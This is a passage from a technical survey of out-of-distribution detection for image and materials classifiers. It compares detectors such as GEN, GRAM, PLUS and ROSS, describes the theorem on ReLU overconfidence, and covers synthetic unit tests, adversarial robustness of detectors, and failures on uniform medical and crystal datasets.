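The first two columns cover networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six datasets, such as house numbers and textures. The last two cover networks trained on some classes of a small dataset and tested on other classes of much the same style. The paper concludes that MixUp hurts both kinds of detection, but its averages show harm only in the first.

### Detectors that depend less on training

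In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, SCALE and ReAct lost the most as accuracy rose above the ordinary network's, while GEN lost almost nothing and KL-matching lost nothing. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, because it did very well on many of them. GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations at several layers with those of the training data, ranked second at 6.5. It was also steadier than SCALE, scoring on average only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the ordinary one.

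Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend distances and feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score, for networks with heavily regularised training. For GRAM, this advice may not apply to near-OOD detection. Only two of their eight test sets are near-OOD, and the synthetic images and digits favour a detector that uses early layers. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% for GRAM on the ordinary ResNet-50, 14 points below the maximum softmax probability. The two studies also used different implementations of GRAM, so the test sets may not fully explain the disagreement.

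In an analysis of variance, the type of test set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the interaction between network and detector 21%, the choice of network alone 10%, and the choice of detector alone 7%. Without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every pairing of network and detector did poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third. The ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, even if the two networks share an architecture and a training set.

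A smaller check on four ViT-B/16 transformers, also trained only on ImageNet-1K, gave similar results. The transformers were more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 but no better at detection, and activation-shaping methods such as ReAct did much worse on them.

### Are detectors only finding misclassified pictures?

A more accurate classifier could look better at OOD detection for a trivial reason. Detectors tend to give misclassified familiar pictures suspicious scores, and an accurate classifier has fewer of them. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, a detector's AUROC is the weighted average

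$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares OOD pictures with correctly labelled ID pictures, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares them with misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured both, and also how well each score separates correct from incorrect labels (AUROC in %, averaged over the networks and types of test set):

| Detector | Correctly labelled and OOD | Misclassified and OOD | Correctly labelled and misclassified |
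|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

For the softmax score, each extra point of accuracy raises AUROC by 0.23 points even if neither part improves. An increase in accuracy from 55% to 76% would therefore add about 5 points to the softmax score's AUROC and nothing to GRAM's. This may partly explain why earlier studies, which relied mainly on the softmax score, found that accuracy and detection improved together.

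The table also shows that detectors do more than find mistakes. A detector that responded only to misclassification could not separate misclassified ID pictures from OOD ones, so it would score about 50% in the second column. All 21 detectors scored higher than that on the ordinary ResNet-50. But these averages include very easy test sets. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score barely separated misclassified pictures from new classes, so the sceptical explanation is close to correct for that score and that kind of input.

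### Training changes that do help

Only two of the 55 alternatives to ordinary training raised the average AUROC in Krumpl and colleagues' study. These were AugMix, which unlike MixUp leaves the labels unchanged, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of alterations. Both gained less than a point on average, but the gain can be larger with a suitable detector. Zhang and colleagues measured the near-OOD AUROC of a ResNet-50 after several kinds of augmentation (in %):

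| Training | Accuracy | Softmax | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.18 | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 | 78.30 | 79.81 |
| RegMixup | 76.68 | 77.04 | 77.68 | 78.45 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 | 79.12 | 78.92 |
| AugMix | **77.63** | **77.49** | **79.94** | **82.16** |

AugMix raised ASH's score by 4.0 points, almost twice what ASH gained over softmax on the ordinary network. On the smaller ImageNet-200, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD score by only 0.5 points. The effect of a training method also depends on the detector. RegMixup, a variant of MixUp that also trains on unblended pictures, raised the softmax score on ImageNet-200 from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%.

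### When pretraining includes the test classes

Pretraining on more data gave the largest improvements, but, as with ImageNet-OOD, the test classes may not be new to the network. ImageNet-21K contains cats, frogs and trucks, so the transformers that Fort and his co-authors tested on CIFAR-10 had probably learned about CIFAR-10's classes during pretraining. On ImageNet, all 980 classes of SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on the full collection has therefore been trained to distinguish those classes from ImageNet-1K's, much like a network trained by outlier exposure on the test classes. Fine-tuning then removes the extra labels, but the network may keep the features it learned for them.

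Whether this invalidates a result depends on the detector's purpose. If an operator only wants to flag objects missing from the classifier's label list, pretraining helps whether or not the network has seen those objects. But the result can't show how the detector would handle objects that are also missing from the pretraining data. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes suggests that broader training helps with these objects too, though the gain may differ for a network pretrained on thousands of classes.

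It is harder to tell whether CLIP and DINOv2 saw the test classes during training, because their training images come from the internet and have no fixed list of classes. Zhang and colleagues included both in OpenOOD as exceptions to the rule that a classifier should train only on in-distribution data. DINOv2 did best in Li and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-OOD, but it is hard to determine how many of the test classes it had seen.

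Results with CLIP also show that accuracy isn't a reliable guide to detection once pretraining differs. Wang, Vaze and Han used CLIP in three ways: matching pictures to class names without further training, fine-tuning the whole network, and training only a new last layer. Only the third followed the relation between accuracy and detection that they had found for other networks.

### PLUS

PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), which Shin and Kim published in November 2026, leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to make better use of its features. It takes the feature directions typical of a picture's predicted class, measures whether the picture activates them in a combination that is normal for that class, and adds the result to an existing detector's score.

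The setup uses only in-distribution data:

1. Scale the penultimate features of every training picture to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that rebuilds each feature vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary has 6,144 directions, and each picture may use at most 32.
3. For each class, find the 16 directions with the highest average weight over the class's training pictures.
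4. Convert these 16 directions into perpendicular axes that span the same space, and store them as the columns of a matrix $Q_c$.
5. Project up to 300 training pictures of the class onto these axes, and compute their mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.

The directions for each class must be fixed because two pictures of the same class usually activate different ones. On ViT-B/16, the active sets of two such pictures shared only about 9% of their combined directions. Without fixed directions, there would be no common coordinates for describing a normal member of the class.

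For a new picture with normalised features $\hat h$ and predicted class $\hat c$, PLUS computes a squared Mahalanobis distance within the 16 dimensions of that class:

$$z = u^\top \Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1} u, \qquad u = Q_{\hat c}^\top(\hat h - b) - \mu_{\hat c},$$

where $b$ is a constant offset learned by the autoencoder. The covariance belongs to the predicted class alone. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 0.1 along one of its axes and 0.5 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to $z$ on the first axis but only 0.36 on the second. The ordinary Mahalanobis score can't make this distinction class by class, because all classes share one covariance matrix. Estimating a separate full matrix for each class would require about 2 million numbers per class on a ResNet-50, from roughly 1,300 pictures. With 16 dimensions, it requires only 136.

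The last step combines $z$ with a base detector's score $s$, oriented so that high values mean unfamiliar:

$$S = \frac{s-\nu_s}{\tau_s} + 0.5\,\frac{z-\nu_z}{\tau_z} .$$

The means $\nu$ and standard deviations $\tau$ come from correctly labelled ID validation pictures. A picture with an average base-detector score and a $z$ three standard deviations above the mean gets a combined score of 1.5. The weight of 0.5 is the same for every network and detector. Computing $z$ takes less than a microsecond per picture, and storing the axes and statistics takes at most 126 MiB for 1,000 classes.

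### Gains in every pairing

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet-1K networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 pairings. The largest gains went to detectors that suited their network badly. ASH on Swin-T rose by 24 points, from 46.5% to 70.8%, which is still below the 76.8% of plain softmax. Gains for detectors that were already good were much smaller. These are the best near-OOD results on the three main networks (AUROC in %):

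| Network | Best detector without PLUS | Best combination with PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1 (relative Mahalanobis++) | 81.5 (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 (ASH) | 81.3 (ASH) |
| Swin-T | 79.7 (relative Mahalanobis++) | 81.6 (GEN) |

The best combinations still rank nearly one pair in five in the wrong order, and their FPR95s lie between 61% and 63%. The choice of network made at least as much difference. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, GEN reached an AUROC of 83.0% without PLUS and 85.0% with it. All seven networks use weights trained on ImageNet-1K, so pretraining on the test classes can't explain these scores.

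Combining two detectors often helps regardless of which two are used, so Shin and Kim also tried existing detectors in place of $z$. On ViT-B/16, adding another detector raised near-OOD AUROC by 3.9 points on average, while adding $z$ raised it by 6.5. Adding $z$ worked better than adding Mahalanobis++ for most base detectors, though on MaxViT-T it did so for only 9 of 17. Adding $z$ to pairs of already combined detectors improved all 714 combinations. PLUS evidently contributes information that the other scores don't capture.

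The ablations show where the information comes from. Each row uses Mahalanobis++ as the base detector (near-OOD AUROC in %):

| Directions for each class | Covariance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PLUS | – | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| 16 random directions | one per class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| 16 most active directions | shared | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| 16 most active directions | one per class | 81.23 | **78.22** | 80.90 |
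| 16 directions of greatest variance in the class | one per class | **81.64** | 76.69 | **81.42** |

Random directions gave no benefit, and a shared covariance gave almost none on the ResNet-50, so PLUS needs both the directions that are typical of a class and the class's own spread along them. The sparse autoencoder is less essential, because principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance, did better on five of the seven networks. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it was never more than 0.9 points behind the best alternative, while principal components were up to 1.9 points behind.

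On far-OOD inputs, PLUS raised AUROC in 321 of 378 comparisons and never lowered it by more than about 1.8 points. The losses were concentrated on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors got worse on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Pictures of pure texture don't deviate much along the directions typical of their predicted class, so $z$ adds mostly noise there.

The near-OOD gains are uneven too. For Mahalanobis++, one of the strongest base detectors, most of the improvement came from SSB-hard rather than NINCO (AUROC in %):

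| Network | SSB-hard | SSB-hard with PLUS | NINCO | NINCO with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| MaxViT-T | 74.9 | 76.1 | 87.0 | 87.6 |

Contamination limits a perfect detector to roughly 79% on SSB-hard, yet GEN with PLUS reaches 81.3% on ConvNeXt-B. Sampling error could explain the excess, but PLUS may also be flagging pictures in which a known object deviates from the usual pattern of its class because it is small or half hidden. Flagging these pictures would raise its score. A more favourable explanation is that SSB-hard's new classes resemble the training classes more closely, and measuring deviation within a class should help most in such cases. Testing PLUS on SSB-hard without the contaminated pictures would show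 which explanation is right.

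## When do the detectors fail on inputs that are far away, hostile or outside photography?

Photographs far from the training data are usually easier to detect than near-OOD ones, but distance does not guarantee detection. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common kind of classifier approaches 100% confidence as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

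### Confidence without limit

The proof covers ReLU networks, including convolutional networks with the usual kinds of pooling. We treat a picture $x$ as a list of numbers and multiply them all by a growing factor $\alpha$.

1. A ReLU outputs either zero or its own input. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the whole network is therefore a linear function plus a constant. The possible patterns of active ReLUs divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions.
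2. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The growing input moves along a straight line, so it can't return to a region it has left. Because the number of regions is finite, it eventually stays in one of them forever.
3. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate, $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the slope for class $k$ and $a_k$ a constant.
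4. The class with the largest slope pulls steadily ahead of all the others, so its softmax probability approaches 100%.

The only exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope, which almost never happens in a normally trained network.

Suppose two classes have the logits $0.3\alpha + 1$ and $0.1\alpha + 2$. At $\alpha = 1$, the second class has the higher probability, 69%. The two classes are tied at $\alpha = 5$, and the first class reaches 99.9% at $\alpha = 40$. Temperature scaling only delays this. With $T = 10$, the first class reaches 99.9% at $\alpha = 355$.

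The theorem is about softmax, but the same reasoning applies to other scores. If at least one slope is positive, the log-sum-exp of the logits also grows without limit, so the energy score moves further into the in-distribution range. The penultimate features usually grow in proportion to $\alpha$ too, so the Mahalanobis distance grows with $\alpha^2$ and eventually crosses the threshold for rejecting the input. Detectors that normalise the features, such as KNN and Mahalanobis++, lose this protection because the direction of the features converges as $\alpha$ grows, and the score levels off at a value that may lie on either side of the threshold.

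Real pictures can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because their colour values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much of the problem remains within the valid range. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and then clipped the values to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped pictures.

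A radial basis function network doesn't behave this way, because each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions all fade to zero far from the data, so the logits become equal and the classes equally probable.

For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues changed the training instead. One version of their method trains the network to give even probabilities on noise images. A stronger version searches around each noise image for the most confidently classified variant and trains on that. These are the AUROCs of the softmax score for CIFAR-10 networks (in %):

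| Compared with CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Training with worst-case noise nearly eliminated overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, but didn't help on the near-OOD set. The theorem still applied, because scaling an input up far enough always produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

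### Black, white and grey

Softmax fails when activations are too strong, and the plain Mahalanobis score can fail when they are too weak. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 groups of 400 synthetic images each to expose such weaknesses. They call the groups unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. A detector fails a test if its FPR95, here the share of the images accepted as in-distribution, is above 10%. Some of the tests are realistic, since a broken camera or a covered lens can produce a completely black picture.

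The table gives the percentage of the images that each of three detectors accepted (FPR95). One of the three networks, a ConvNeXt, was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the other two were also trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
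| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A single average can mislead. For example, the pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score detected about 97% of the monochrome pictures but none of the black ones.

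ViM and the two Mahalanobis scores did well on NINCO's photographs, but each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined. A score that uses only the cosine similarity of the features, ignoring their length, failed several tests on only seven networks.

Müller and Hein traced the failures to the short feature vectors that such images produce. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. After they normalised the features, it passed every test on all three models. Short feature vectors are less of a problem for softmax, because when the features are close to zero, each logit is close to its offset $b_k$, and the probabilities are nearly even if the offsets are similar.

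### Pictures altered to deceive

None of the inputs discussed so far were designed to fool the detector. An adversary can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the effect depends on whether the change targets the classifier or the detector.

In the first case, the adversary alters a familiar picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors flag such pictures, and rated only the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores as even partly robust. Softmax confidence can do worse than chance. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, it separated altered pictures from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 3.4%, which means that the altered pictures nearly always received higher confidence. Whether missing such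 pictures counts as a failure of OOD detection depends on the definition. An altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the change is a covariate shift, but the label is wrong and a warning would be useful.

An adversary can target the OOD score itself, making an unfamiliar picture look familiar or a familiar one look unfamiliar. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that very small changes could fool the leading detectors of the time. The paper's defence, ALOE, trains the network on altered versions of both familiar and OOD pictures. It reportedly raised AUROC under attack by 58 points on CIFAR-10 and 47 on CIFAR-100.

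Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that earlier evaluations had often used weak attacks. Some attacked only the classifier, and others altered only the unfamiliar pictures. For CIFAR-10, the ALOE paper allowed changes of at most 1/255 of each colour value's range. Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, which are still hard to notice, and attacked the whole detector. Under these attacks, almost all of the earlier defences, including ALOE, did worse than guessing.

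One proposed defence trains a separate network to distinguish in-distribution features from OOD ones, using altered images of both kinds and artificial features made by a generator. It did much better than earlier defences under the same attack. However, it needs a classifier that is already robust, some OOD data and a lot of training, so it loses most of the convenience of a post-hoc detector.

ROSS, by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leaves the classifier unchanged. It makes 25 copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and applies an existing score, such as GEN, to all of them. Let $m$ be the median of the 25 scores, where a high value means familiar, and $\sigma$ the median distance of the scores from $m$. The threshold $t$ is the value that 95% of familiar pictures exceed. If $m$ is below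 $t$, it is the final score. Otherwise the score is

$$S = t + (m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.05 .$$

If $m$ is one unit above the threshold, a picture with stable scores ($\sigma = 0.05$) ends up 2 units above it, while one with unstable scores ($\sigma = 0.5$) ends up only 1.1 units above it. The bonus for stability applies only above the threshold because some far-OOD pictures have low but very stable scores.

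The table gives AUROCs in % for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The first three columns show the effect of larger changes to the OOD images, and the last shows the effect of changes to the in-distribution images.

| Score | OOD altered, 2/255 | OOD altered, 4/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 | ID altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 | 20.8 |
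| ODIN | 52.6 | 25.9 | 5.6 | 24.8 |
| PRO with GEN | 73.0 | 41.3 | 10.5 | 56.0 |
| ROSS with softmax | 77.7 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| ROSS with GEN | **78.8** | **71.6** | **54.3** | **56.9** |

PRO searches for low scores, so it works much better when an adversary lowers the scores of familiar pictures than when the adversary raises the scores of unfamiliar ones. Stoica and colleagues expected ODIN to have the opposite weakness because it pushes scores up, but on CIFAR-10 it also did worse when the adversary altered the unfamiliar pictures.

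ROSS performs far better than the other scores, but at the largest change it is only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100 it fell below chance, to between 38% and 45%. The attacks targeted the underlying score and not ROSS's formula, so the results are weak evidence of how ROSS would perform against an adversary who knows it is in use. The noise also worsens detection on unaltered images. With GEN, ROSS had a near-OOD AUROC of 85.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 data, about three points below GEN alone, and it needs 25 forward passes.

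### Predicting the properties of materials

Most detectors in use today were designed and tested on photographs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tests them on networks that predict a physical property of a crystal, such as its refractive index or stiffness, from the arrangement of its atoms. Detection matters here because researchers use these networks to search for new materials, which are likely to differ from the training data, and a wrong prediction can waste an expensive simulation or experiment.

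The benchmark combines five properties, four network architectures and 15 ways of defining an unfamiliar material. One definition separates materials that contain oxygen from those that don't, and another separates cubic crystals from the rest. The network trains on the larger group, and the smaller group serves as OOD data. After dropping groups that were too small, Yu and colleagues had 264 combinations and ran most of them three times.

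None of the 15 detectors worked. Each had a median AUROC within one point of the 50% expected from chance. Cosine similarity to the closest training material had the highest mean AUROC, 53.1%, but it exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of settings.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features with labelled ID and OOD examples, much like the oracle that Li and colleagues used for photographs. The results differed sharply by property (average AUROC in %):

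| Property | Linear classifier with OOD labels | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Shear modulus | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Bulk modulus | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Formation energy | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Phonon frequency | 49.9 | 50.6 |

For the first two properties, the features sometimes contained a strong signal, since the labelled classifier came close to 100% in a few settings where the detectors stayed near 50% or 60%. For the other three, neither the classifier nor a small neural network used in its place found a signal. Yu and colleagues suggest that the networks trained to predict these properties keep only the information the prediction requires. The bulk modulus, for example, depends largely on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without encoding which elements are present.

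This explanation fits some of the results better than others. Formation energy depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so it would be odd for the features to hold no trace of them. The shear and bulk modulus datasets are the same size and use the same 15 splits, yet the labelled classifier averaged 60% on one and 49% on the other.

MOOD also tests only some of the usual detectors. A network that predicts a single number has no class logits, so softmax and energy scores can't be applied. ViM must be used without its logit term, and the Mahalanobis score needs clusters found by an algorithm instead of classes.

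Failing to flag an OOD material is not always harmful, because in 111 of the 264 settings the network predicted the OOD materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. In the other 153, the detectors did a little better where the errors were worse. The cosine detector's AUROC was about 18 points higher for each doubling of the error on OOD materials relative to familiar ones, although this relation explained less than half of the variation. The detector's average AUROC over those 153 settings was still only 54.9%.

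### Networks trained on one kind of picture

Detectors can also fail on images when the training set is too uniform. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, but a medical or industrial classifier may train on images from one type of instrument. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight uniform datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, rocks and yoga poses. Ordinary classifiers trained on them sometimes had FPR95s above 50%, even on images from a different field.

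The proposed explanation is similar to the one for the network that could tell cats from trucks but not cats from dogs. All the tissue images look like microscope slides, so representing that property doesn't help the network tell them apart during training. A satellite image may then produce features similar to those of some tissue.

Yang and colleagues measured how far the features had narrowed by their effective rank,

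$$r = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Bigr),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the features' variance in direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over eight directions, $r$ is 8. Their ResNet-50s had 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On the rocks it was about 62 times that number, because rocks of the same class vary so much in appearance.

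However, the narrowing is only partial. In 28 of 30 tests on those six datasets, unfamiliar pictures had more of their features outside the main directions than familiar ones did, so some signal remains, even if the standard scores use it poorly.

In pathology, a single image can contain both familiar and unfamiliar content. A scanned tissue slide can have billions of pixels and show a tumour, healthy tissue and fat side by side. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that much earlier work avoided this problem by testing small patches or easy cases, such as prostate cancer against healthy colon tissue.

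ZIO detects out-of-distribution pathology slides with a network pretrained on pathology images and text. For each known disease, it averages two feature vectors, one computed from descriptions of the disease and one from a single example slide. A new slide's score is its highest cosine similarity to any of these averages. ZIO's developers tested it on more than 14,700 slides from five collections, including rare diseases and other near-OOD cases. It did better than 40 existing detectors that used the same pretrained features.

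The comparison may be unfair to those detectors. Most of them need a trained classifier, so Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the pretrained feature vectors. A ResNet is built to find patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring entries in a feature vector aren't related in that way. ZIO doesn't use this classifier, which could explain part of its lead.

NINCO's near-OOD images include species that look much like an ImageNet-1K class. With the Mahalanobis score, the vision transformer that did best on NINCO overall accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, tending to confuse them with sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. The fur seals can be distinguished from sea lions, since a transformer with the ImageNet-21K labels classified 92% of them as fur seals. A wildlife survey that relied on such a detector to find unexpected species would miss nearly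 all of these seals and spiders.

The evidence for text comes from smaller tests. Detectors did poorly in the language-inference test by Li and colleagues and on Balachandran's newsgroup posts.

### What separates success from failure

A post-hoc detector works when whatever makes an input unfamiliar changes the network's features, and the score correctly indicates unfamiliarity when they change. Black pictures change the features drastically, but the plain Mahalanobis score wrongly indicates that they are familiar. A better formula corrects this. For the bulk modulus, results from the labelled classifier suggest that the features don't respond to what makes the inputs unfamiliar, in which case no formula can help. An adversary can defeat a detector that normally meets both conditions by choosing a change to the input that moves the score in the wrong direction.

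Features can also meet the first condition for one kind of unfamiliar input but not another. Yang and colleagues ran the general-purpose network DINOv2 on their eight datasets without training it on the classes. Its FPR95 was 1.09% for pictures from other fields, on which the specialised classifiers did badly, but 81.21% for new classes from the same field, because it had not been trained to recognise which differences between, say, two tissues matter.

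They then tried to combine the two by training a specialised classifier to also reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the known classes. With a ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on pictures from other fields by 12 points for the Mahalanobis score, 11 for ViM and 13 for KNN, without reducing classification accuracy. The owner has to retrain the classifier, but it then runs as fast as before because DINOv2 is needed only during training.
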